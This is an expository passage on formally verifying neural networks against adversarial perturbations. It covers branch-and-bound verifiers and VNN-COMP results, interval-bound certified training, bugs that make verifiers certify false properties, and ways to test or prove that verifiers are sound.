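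The order of the splits affects how many cases the verifier has to examine. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, rank the unstable ReLUs by how much each one loosens the current bound. They score each unit by multiplying its weight in the bound by the largest gap between the triangle's upper line and the ReLU, which is −l·u/(u − l) at v = 0, and split the unit with the highest score. In the maximum example, the gap is 0.5 and the weight is 1, so their product accounts for the whole error. Computing all the scores takes about as long as computing one gradient, and the splits were about as good as those of a method that needs more computation.

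Tighter relaxations can also reduce the number of cases. Mao and colleagues prove that, with the worst order of splits, branch and bound never needs more cases with the best layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But each case takes longer to bound with the tighter relaxation. Mao and colleagues report that existing branch-and-bound verifiers all use single-neuron relaxations.

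### How many cases there can be

Halving the range of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, too many for any computer to bound, and the halved ranges may still be too wide. The same step gives only 32 boxes for an aircraft controller with five inputs. Verifiers therefore tend to split the inputs when there are few of them, and to split ReLUs in image classifiers.

Splitting ReLUs can also produce an enormous number of cases, and probably no method avoids this in general, because Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Some papers call verification coNP-hard instead, because they ask whether there is no counterexample.

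The problem is hard because ReLU networks can encode logical formulas. If 1 represents "true" and 0 represents "false", then for the clause "a or b or not c", the unit ReLU(c − a − b) is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no logical meaning, but a − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If a network adds up one such term for every clause and every variable, its output is 0 for some input exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. Proving that the output is always positive therefore means proving that the formula can never be true.

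So unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all networks. The same limit applies to relaxations, because one that was always exact and fast to compute would provide such a verifier. This doesn't mean that any particular network is hard to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results on a benchmark of 100 networks built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven verifiers solved all 100, while two others solved 59 and 44.

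### What verifiers solve before time runs out

A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide every property only if it has unlimited time. In practice, people stop it after a few minutes or hours, and it answers "unknown" if any cases are still open. Some of the properties it leaves undecided may be true, so a complete verifier with a time limit is incomplete. It is still sound and usually proves far more than interval analysis, but its "unknown" also means that the property could be true or false. Whether it answers "unknown" may also depend on the computer, since a faster machine might have finished in time.

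The competition shows what complete verifiers can do under such limits. Each benchmark's proposers set a time limit for each problem, and the rules capped the total at six hours per benchmark. A timeout or an "unknown" scored zero. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds, slopes tuned for each problem, and branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best verifiers are converging on this design, usually running on graphics processors.

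In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082. The results for the individual benchmarks add up to 2,699 problems, so it solved about 95% and left 124 open. Even if all 124 open properties are true, it proved 92% of the true ones.

This average hides large differences. A single benchmark of small sentence classifiers supplied 40% of the problems, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Nearly all of the open problems came from three image benchmarks. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks, where the last two come from a separate track that fewer verifiers entered:

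| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
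| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers (photographs) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks. Each network has only 300 ReLUs, but when researchers first verified them in 2017, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

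The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 problem and only 62.5% of the transformer problems. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable. The transformer problems change every pixel, though only by 1/255 of the brightness range. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose than ReLUs.

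The transformer benchmark was also designed to be difficult. It leaves out most pictures for which an attack had found a counterexample, as well as those that a simple version of CROWN could easily prove. The 62.5% is therefore the success rate on this harder set, and the rate on ordinary pictures might be quite different. The benchmark appears again in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

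## Can a network be trained so that interval proofs exist?

The verifiers in the previous section analyze a finished network more precisely, using tighter relaxations or more cases. A developer who still controls the training can instead keep the fast interval analysis and look for weights that give it precise bounds. This is possible because the precision of interval bounds depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute.

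### Weights that cancel

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units, one output and no ReLUs. The first layer has the weights W₁ = (1, 1)ᵀ, so both hidden units equal x. If x can move by ε in either direction, the radius of the output is

interval radius = |W₂||W₁|ε
true radius = |W₂W₁|ε

With W₂ = (1, −1), the network computes x − x. The true radius is 0, but the interval radius is 2ε. With W₂ = (1, 1), it computes 2x, and both radii are 2ε. The weights W₂ = (0, 0) give the same function as x − x, but with an interval radius of 0.

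In a two-layer linear network, each route from an input through a hidden unit to an output contributes the product of its two weights. Interval analysis adds the absolute values of these products, whereas in the true radius products with opposite signs cancel. The two radii are equal exactly when, for each input and output, all the nonzero products between them have the same sign. Mao, Müller and colleagues prove this in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2024).

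The condition allows negative weights. For example, W₁ = (1, −1)ᵀ and W₂ = (1, −1) also give 2x with exact bounds. But it is very restrictive, because if no weight is zero, every output must respond to the inputs with the same pattern of signs or its exact reverse. In an image classifier like this, if brightening one pixel raises the score for "cat" and lowers the score for "dog", then brightening any other pixel must also move the two scores in opposite directions. With ten inputs and ten outputs, a developer could choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely. Zero weights relax the restriction by letting separate hidden units serve different inputs and outputs, but this takes more units.

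### Training on interval bounds

Gowal's group and a group led by Mirman both published methods for interval training in 2018. Ordinary training lowers a loss that depends on the network's scores for each picture. Interval training uses the worst scores that the interval bounds allow. Let mᵢ be the interval lower bound on the correct score minus the score of class i. The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, then becomes

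loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Because the bounds are sound, this is never lower than the true worst-case loss in the region. An attack gives a loss that is never higher. Once the interval loss for a picture is below log 2 (about 0.69), every mᵢ must be positive, so the network has an interval proof for that picture.

The interval rules use only multiplication, addition, absolute values and ReLUs, so a program can calculate how the loss changes with each weight and adjust the weights as in ordinary training. Suppose again that two hidden units both equal x, and that the output weights are a and −b, with a > 0 and b ≥ 0. The output is (a − b)x and the interval radius is (a + b)ε. An ordinary loss depends only on a − b, so it is the same for a = 3, b = 2 as for a = 1, b = 0. The interval radius is 5ε for the first pair and ε for the second, so interval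 training favours the second. It removes contributions that cancel, and does so more strongly as ε grows. This reduces accuracy when the cancellation is useful, for instance when a later layer subtracts two features that depend on the same pixels.

At the start, the weights are random and the bounds so loose that training on the full region is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε gradually from 0 to its final value over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training pictures). During the same period they moved from the ordinary loss to the interval loss by lowering κ from 1 to 0 in

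κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · interval loss

Later researchers shortened this schedule with better initial weights, and many dropped the gradual change in κ. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos concluded in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), based on an automated search over training settings, that dropping it was a mistake. Their best networks were trained on the ordinary loss for longer than earlier ones.

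### How tight the bounds become

Mao and colleagues measure *tightness* as the true radius divided by the interval radius. It is 1 if the interval bounds are exact and close to 0 if they are very loose. In the example, it is 0 for W₂ = (1, −1) and 1 for W₂ = (1, 1). Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the tightness.

Tightness is low when the weights are random. With n hidden units between two linear layers, each input has n paths to each output, with random signs. The sum of their contributions grows like √n because many cancel, but the sum of their absolute values grows like n. Tightness is therefore about √(π/(2n)), or 0.056 for 500 units, which makes the interval bounds about 18 times too wide. It falls exponentially with depth, to below one in a million for ten such layers.

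Computing the true range of a large ReLU network is impractical, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness on an infinitely small box around a picture, where the network is linear. On a small digit classifier, the measured tightness was within 0.5% of the exact value for radii up to the one used in training, and within about 2% at twice that radius. But this measure can leave out looseness that comes from unstable ReLUs. For y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0.3, only one ReLU is active, so the measured tightness is 1. Over the whole region from −1 to 1, the interval range is twice as wide as the true one. Mao and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, since only about 1% of the units are unstable at the usual radii.

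They then compared five training methods on CIFAR-10, using a network with four layers. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. Here ε is 2/255, so each colour value can change by two of its 255 steps:

| Training method | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks only | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
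| COLT (attacks and a tighter relaxation) | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R (attacks and a small interval penalty) | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR (intervals on small boxes) | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Intervals on the full region | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Ordinary accuracy falls in every row as tightness rises. The network with the highest certified accuracy has a tightness of only 0.033, which is possible because the verifier used branch and bound to make up for loose bounds. Tightness matters more at 8/255, where SABR and full interval training certify about 31%, compared with 28% for IBP-R and 27% for COLT.

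Width helps more than depth. When Mao and colleagues used interval training on networks of 3 to 13 layers, the share of *training* images with interval proofs rose up to 7 layers and then fell. Widening a 7-layer network kept raising this share, but by smaller and smaller amounts. One reason is that interval bounds get looser when a layer compresses many values into few units. Data that varies in only k directions can pass through a layer of k units and be recovered exactly, but the interval box grows in proportion to k. If the layer has as many units as inputs, each value can have its own unit, so the box need not grow.

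Widening a network improves certified accuracy on test images only modestly. Doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.8% to 63.3%. Mao and colleagues' table shows a drop from 34.2% to 34.0% for interval training at 8/255, although they say that certified accuracy improved in every setting.

### Why looser bounds often train better

A tighter relaxation proves more about a given network, so it ought to be better for training too. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that it usually isn't. They trained the same networks with five relaxations and used the same relaxation for the proofs afterwards. The table lists the relaxations from loosest to tightest, with radii of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

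| Relaxation | Bounds jump as weights change | Highly sensitive to weights | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | no | no | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | yes | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | yes | yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | no | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | yes | yes | 70.2% | out of memory |

hBox treats unstable ReLUs like intervals but keeps exact linear expressions for everything else, so its bounds are never looser than interval bounds. It would therefore prove robustness for at least 86.8% of the MNIST pictures on the interval-trained network. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so better weights existed and gradient descent failed to find them. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem: with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation can't do worse.

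They blame two properties of the loss. One is that it can jump when a weight changes slightly. An example is y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x and the weight w both between −1 and 1. The true minimum of y is 1 for every w, and the interval lower bound is also 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line whose slope switches from 0 to 1 when w becomes positive, so its lower bound on y drops from 1 to almost 0. Gradient descent uses the gradient of the loss to predict the effect of a small step, but the gradient on either side of the jump doesn't reflect the jump.

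The other property is sensitivity. Interval bounds are a piecewise linear function of the first layer's weights. In CROWN and DeepZ, the slope of the upper line for an unstable ReLU is u/(u − l), which depends on the weights. Later layers add and multiply these fractions, so the final bound can be a ratio of high-degree polynomials. For five affine layers of 100 units, the upper limit on the degree is about 5 billion. The degree in real networks may be far lower, but such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

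Five relaxations are too few to establish this explanation, so direct interventions are more convincing. Jovanović and colleagues artificially loosened interval bounds in two ways, one smooth and one with many jumps. The version with jumps was always tighter, but at one setting it certified only 57% of MNIST images on average, compared with 80% for the smooth version. When it had few jumps, however, the tighter version did slightly better.

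In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tried the opposite intervention, replacing the loss at each set of weights with its average over small random changes to them. This turns jumps into slopes and flattens small dips. Without smoothing, intervals certified 91.2% and DeepPoly 90.0%. With the more efficient of two smoothing methods, intervals fell to 90.5% and DeepPoly rose to 91.9%. This is good evidence that optimisation causes much of the paradox, although the best DeepPoly result beat the best interval result by only 0.7 percentage points.

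Combining the two kinds of bounds can also work. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden units and CROWN for the output, then usually shifts towards pure intervals during training. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledged that this hybrid can often beat intervals. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues obtained 60.9% certified accuracy with CROWN-IBP and 56.0% with intervals. The best settings at this radius kept a larger share of the CROWN bounds until the end of training, while those at 8/255 dropped them almost completely. Although jumps and sensitivity make training harder, the extra precision of CROWN bounds can still improve certified accuracy at small radii.

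### Mixing intervals with attacks

Most recent methods combine interval bounds with attacks instead of tighter relaxations. SABR runs an attack and then applies interval analysis to a small box around the point it finds. On a 7-layer network at 2/255, shrinking this box raised both ordinary and certified accuracy until its radius was about 0.4 times the full one. MTL-IBP adds the two losses:

α · interval loss + (1 − α) · attack loss

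*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes CC-IBP, which mixes the scores before computing the loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes the success of such methods to their ability to move continuously between the attack loss and the interval loss.

These mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so they are not sound bounds. This can't lead to false proofs, because a sound verifier checks the finished network, but a poor training loss can produce a network for which few proofs succeed.

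De Palma also uses a *teacher*, a network trained only against attacks, and trains a second network, the *student*, to reproduce the teacher's internal features while keeping the student's interval bounds tight. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train the student to copy the teacher's output probabilities instead. Their teacher for 2/255 classified 88.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 72.4% under a strong set of attacks. But a branch-and-bound verifier, given 1,000 seconds per picture, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten it tried. The student classified 79.2% correctly and withstood the attacks on 68.4%. The verifier proved robustness for 65.1%, leaving only about 3% of the pictures undecided.

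### Accuracies on CIFAR-10 in 2026

COLT's certified accuracy of about 60% at 2/255 dates from 2020. The next table gives more recent figures, with ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second. The first four rows are from Kaulen and colleagues, and the others are from Melis and colleagues, who also quote results from other groups:

| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
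| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% |
| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% |
| De Palma's teacher method | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% |
| Melis and colleagues' teacher method | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
| SortNet (no ReLUs) | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% |

Small differences between the top results mean little. Kaulen and colleagues found that repeating the same training with different random seeds could change results by about half a percentage point. They also tuned their settings on the test images, as is common in this field, and showed that this inflates the results. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already found that much of the claimed advantage of newer methods disappears when older ones are tuned as carefully.

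Some of these proofs are not interval proofs. Kaulen and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per picture. When they retrained SABR with its original settings for 2/255, CROWN without branch and bound verified 46.3% of the pictures, whereas SABR's developers had reported 62.8% with a complete verifier. A network from plain interval training reached 53.2% with CROWN alone. The older method may therefore be better for someone who needs proofs that take little computation. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers return to training networks that can be verified with little computation.

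### How much of the gap do the theorems explain?

The impossibility theorem explains none of the gap between these figures and 100%, because the approximation theorem still applies at these fixed radii. But that theorem starts from a function that already gives the right answers, while training has to find such a function from images other than the test images, using a network of practical size.

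Training settings account for a substantial part of the gap at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues kept the CROWN-IBP method the same but searched for better settings, which raised its ordinary accuracy from the 67.6% reported in *CTBENCH* to 76.3%, and its certified accuracy from 57.1% to 60.9%. Training too hard for tight bounds accounts for another part, since SABR's ordinary and certified accuracy both improved when its boxes were made smaller. These effects overlap, and no experiment here separates their contributions.

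Neither better tuning nor lighter pressure has helped much at 8/255. Plain interval training certifies 35.4%, and the best ReLU network in the table certifies 35.8%. SortNet certifies 40.4% on the same images, so higher certified accuracy is possible. Its architecture ensures, even before training, that no output changes by more than the largest change in any input.

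## How can a verifier certify something false?

Certified accuracy is only as reliable as the verifier. An incorrect rule or a bug can make a verifier certify a false property, and researchers have found cases of this in some of the best verifiers.

### One wrong rule

The interval rule for subtraction is easy to get wrong. If a lies in [l, u] and b lies in [l′, u′], then a − b lies in [l − u′, u − l′]. A programmer might instead subtract matching bounds, which gives [l − l′, u − u′]. If a and b are independent inputs that each lie in [0, 1], the result is [0, 0] instead of [−1, 1]. The verifier would then certify that the two inputs are always equal, even though a = 1 and b = 0 is possible.

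The error spreads to everything computed from the difference. Consider the network

z = 0.5 − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)

which computes 0.5 − |a − b| and has the true range [−0.5, 0.5]. With the wrong rule, both differences have the interval [0, 0], both ReLUs return 0, and the output appears to be exactly 0.5. The verifier reports that it has proved z > 0, but z is −0.5 at a = 1 and b = 0.

The ReLU and output-layer rules are both correct here. Each returns bounds that contain every value that can result from the box it receives, but that box no longer contains the network's actual values. The induction behind soundness therefore fails at the subtraction, and the final bounds are not evidence that the network meets any requirement, even one it does meet.

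The wrong rule can also produce an empty interval. For example, it turns [0, 1] − [0, 3] into [0, −2], whose lower bound is above its upper bound. Some verifiers take an empty interval to mean that no input can reach that point in the network, so they would then "prove" any requirement.

The mistake can even look like an improvement, because an unsound rule often produces the tighter bounds and additional proofs that developers of verifiers want. For x − x, the correct rule gives [−1, 1], while the wrong one gives [0, 0], which is the exact answer.

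A simple test catches this mistake by running the network on a few random inputs and checking that every unit's value lies within its bounds. Almost any pair of inputs puts a − b outside [0, 0]. ACT, one of the verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, includes a check of this kind. But random inputs rarely take a unit near its extremes. The sum of 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can be as high as 784, but for random pixels it nearly always lies between 360 and 425, so the test would almost certainly miss a badly wrong upper bound of 500.

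### Three sources of error

Errors can enter a verifier in three ways:

- The mathematical rule is false, like the subtraction rule above.
- The rule is correct, but the program doesn't implement it properly or applies it to a layer that violates its assumptions.
- The verifier passes part of the problem to an external solver, which wrongly answers that no counterexample exists.

Elsaleh and Katz (2023) observe in *DelBugV* that modern verifiers typically use methods that are sound in theory, but bugs in the code can still make the results wrong. Rounding can also make bounds slightly too tight, even if the rules, the code and the solver's method are all correct.

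A program can also check the wrong requirement. Until 2026, the competition used VNN-LIB 1.0, a file format for requirements that had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, so the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The 2026 competition introduced a version with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

### Why a false proof can go unnoticed

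Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but refuting a false proof requires finding a real counterexample, which may be very hard.

The competition's scoring reflects this difference. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, they accept the claim of a violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample.

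The vision-transformer benchmark described earlier was new in 2023. The α,β-CROWN team had filtered out images with known counterexamples, and no tool found any others in the competition. The verifier Marabou reported a proof for every problem. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) explains the error in a footnote. Marabou first computed DeepPoly-style bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which could return "infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists, on problems where counterexamples were expected.

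The α,β-CROWN team found the error. A year later, Brix, Bak and colleagues repeated the footnote in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), including the remark that Marabou's developers were still looking into the error.

Many of Marabou's verdicts may still have been correct, since α,β-CROWN later proved 125 of the 200 problems. But a user who had only Marabou's verdicts couldn't have told which were correct.

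When two verifiers disagree, one has reported a proof and the other a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it. If the counterexample is genuine, the verifier that reported a proof is faulty. Otherwise the verifier that reported the counterexample is faulty, although this doesn't show that the other one's proof is correct. DelBugV then shrinks the network while preserving the disagreement, because a verifier's bug is easier for developers to find with a small network. *DeepGalaxy* (2022) looks for bugs in verifiers by altering both the networks and the requirements.

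### Planting counterexamples

Testers who know the right answer in advance don't have to depend on disagreements. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have counterexamples at points they had chosen, so any proof that a verifier reports for the region around one of those points is false.

The counterexamples also had to be hard to find. Most verifiers run a quick attack before they compute any bounds, and if the attack succeeds, the test never reaches the code that produces proofs. The training therefore had two aims:

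1. The network should misclassify each planted point, but only just. The loss stops pushing once the wrong score exceeds the right one by 0.01, because a larger margin makes the point easier for an attack to find.
2. The network should classify everything else in the region correctly. For this, Zhou and colleagues used adversarial training with PGD. They also reused the attacks from up to 300 recent rounds, because training on a new attack often undid what the network had learned from earlier ones.

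Both details were necessary. Zhou and colleagues tested them on four small convolutional networks. Without the limit on the margin, an average of at most 1.2 out of 10 counterexamples stayed hidden, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the limit. Without the reuse of earlier attacks, no counterexample stayed hidden.

Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks on random numbers with random labels. The networks have nine designs, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Each network takes an input with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates and classifies it into one of two classes. The team planted 10 counterexamples in each network, all close to a corner of the permitted region. They also included 10 ordinary problems per network so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

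After training, the researchers attacked every region again, running PGD from 1,000 starting points for 5,000 steps each and then AutoAttack, a suite of several attacks. The attacks found no counterexample in 206 of the 260 problems with planted ones, and those 206 went into the benchmark. The counterexamples occupy very small pockets. In one network with a permitted change of 0.5 per coordinate, moving each coordinate of a counterexample by about 0.0003 was enough, on average, to restore the correct label.

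### False proofs in three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice, once splitting the units and once splitting the input box. The table shows every network on which a verifier reported a false proof. The two numbers for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for splitting units and splitting inputs:

| Network | Permitted change | Inputs | Planted counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
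|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 0.2 | 75 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling | 0.5 | 25 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh | 0.2 | 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer | 0.2 | 25 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer | 0.2 | 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs, but neither supports the vision transformers. The 100% failure rates on average pooling come from only ten problems, and α,β-CROWN gave correct or inconclusive answers on all other network types. But one counterexample is enough to show that a proof is wrong, so the small sample doesn't weaken the finding that all three verifiers were unsound.

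The false proofs on average pooling came from auto_LiRPA, a library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across the image and outputs the average inside it. The width of the window is the *kernel size*, and the distance it moves each time is the *stride*. If the two are equal, the windows don't overlap. The library computed bounds as if they were always equal and gave no warning when they weren't.

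To see how this can make bounds too tight, take three values p₁, p₂ and p₃, a window of two values, and a stride of one. The layer outputs (p₁ + p₂)/2 and (p₂ + p₃)/2. If the next unit adds them, the result is

p₁/2 + p₂ + p₃/2

and if each value can move by 1 in either direction, the sum can move by 2. Code that assumes separate windows may count p₂ in only one of them and conclude that the sum can move by at most 1.5.

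The auto_LiRPA library applied a correct rule for averages outside the rule's assumptions. Its developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, adopted the fix. Before that, comparing the two could have been misleading, because they ran the same faulty code and agreed on the same false proofs.

The cause of Marabou's false proofs is less certain. Its developers suspect the interaction with Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems but haven't identified the bug, which may be in Gurobi, in the problem Marabou sends to Gurobi, or in the way Marabou reads the answer. Marabou 2023's results on the ordinary problems were also a warning sign, because it reported proofs for all of the vision-transformer problems and half of the Tanh problems, while no other verifier proved any of them.

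### What a verifier can pass without being sound

If a verifier certifies a property despite a planted counterexample, it is unsound. Passing such tests doesn't prove that it is sound, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust.

Zhou and colleagues measured how large an error has to be before their benchmark reveals it. They put artificial bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested the altered verifiers on four small convolutional networks. One bug shrank the input region and all the intermediate bounds towards the values for the original input. The planted counterexamples lie near the edge of the region, so shrinking it by a little more than 2% excludes them. Yet no verifier reported a false proof until the shrinkage reached 26%, and on one network it had to reach about 50%.

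The other bug made the verifier discard some of its cases at random without examining them. No false proofs appeared until it discarded at least 38% of them. This is probably because each split turns one open case into two. A verifier that discards a third of the new cases still has more cases than before, so it tends to run out of time and return "unknown".

Problems that are too hard for a verifier therefore can't reveal its bugs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of the ordinary problems on the vision transformers, so the absence of false proofs there is weak evidence that they handle transformers soundly. Zhou and colleagues kept the networks small because larger ones would have caused more timeouts and revealed fewer bugs. But the benchmark would miss a bug that occurs only in large networks or in layers it doesn't contain. The planted points may also become easier to find as attacks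 improve, and Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks when that happens.

Competitions have since adopted tests with known answers. The regular track in 2026 included 60 problems based on SoundnessBench. It also included the benchmark of 100 networks built from logical formulas, half of which can be satisfied. Edoardo Manino proposed and designed that benchmark to test verifiers for bugs. However, the organisers list using known answers as the ground truth among their ideas for future competitions.

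The 2026 results give only a rough picture of soundness, because the organisers count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's developer mentions a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so many of its 955 errors may be unrelated to false proofs. SobolBox is a clearer case, because its developer describes its proofs as unsound. It samples inputs, searches for the network's extreme outputs, and reports a proof if the extremes it finds satisfy the requirement. SobolBox reported 204 such proofs, and the competition recorded at most two errors. The other verdicts may well be true, but a tool that proves nothing can evidently finish the competition with almost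 no recorded errors.

The same caution applies to Vibecheck, which finished second. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems in the regular track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and doesn't appear in the list of errors. But 1,947 of its answers were claims of proof, and nobody has shown that the code behind them is sound.

### Proving the rules

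Tests can only find errors, so some researchers try to prove there are none, for example by having a computer check the bounding rules.

*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) presents a small programming language in which a developer states what the bounds for each unit mean, how to compute new bounds for each kind of operation, and in what order the bounds pass through the network. A rule set takes a few dozen lines, compared with thousands in existing libraries. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a checker called ProveSound and uses DeepPoly as an example. DeepPoly stores two linear bounds and two numerical bounds for each unit, and the developer states that the unit's value lies within both pairs.

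The checker then has to prove the induction step: if the bounds on the inputs to an operation are correct, so are the new bounds. It turns this into a question for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions on numbers has a solution. For the lower bound in the wrong subtraction rule, the question is whether there are numbers with

l ≤ a ≤ u, l′ ≤ b ≤ u′, and a − b < l − l′

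For example, the values l = l′ = 0, u = u′ = 1, a = 0 and b = 1 satisfy all the conditions, so the rule is unsound. For the correct rule, the last condition becomes a − b < l − u′, which is impossible because a is at least l and b is at most u′. The bounds are also variables, so one check covers every pair of intervals.

The proofs hold for any network design up to a chosen size. Singh and colleagues report that checking the rules of leading verifiers takes a few minutes. Users still have to trust the SMT solver and the translation from the checked rules to the program that runs. If a verifier uses separate, hand-optimised code, a proof about the rules doesn't cover that code. Such a proof might not have revealed the pooling bug either, since the rule for averages was correct but the library applied it to the wrong values.

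### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also supply a proof with each verdict, for a separate, much simpler program called a *proof checker* to check. If the checker works correctly and is given the right problem, it won't accept a false certificate, even when the verifier has an error. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this method to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

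A verifier proves that a property is false by giving a counterexample, and that it is true by giving a tree that records how it split the problem into cases. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), each branching point in the tree is a case split, and each case at the end of a branch has a list of multipliers that can be used to derive a contradiction.

Take the earlier example that defeated interval narrowing. Two numbers x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and a counterexample would have to satisfy

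x₁ − x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0

with x₁ at least 0.5 away from zero. The proof splits this into the cases x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ ≤ −0.5. In both cases the multipliers can be 1 and 1. Adding the two equations gives 2x₁ = 0, but 2x₁ is at least 1 in one case and at most −1 in the other. The checker needs only to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility, add the equations, and compare the result with the bounds.

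*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) gives the general form. Write the equations as A·v = 0, where v is the vector of all the variables and each variable has a lower and an upper bound. A proof is a vector w such that

wᵀ·A·v < 0 for every v within the bounds

Any solution would satisfy A·v = 0, which would make the left-hand side zero, so no solution exists. By the Farkas lemma, a standard result about linear constraints, such a w exists whenever the equations and bounds have no solution. Checking w takes little computation, although finding it may take a lot. Once the checker has collected the terms, each variable occurs only once in wᵀ·A·v, so interval analysis gives the exact maximum of that expression.

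If a numerical error makes the verifier produce a faulty proof, the check fails for at least one case and the user gets a warning. Sometimes the property is true even though the proof is faulty. Isac and colleagues suggest that a proof-producing SMT solver could then replace the faulty part.

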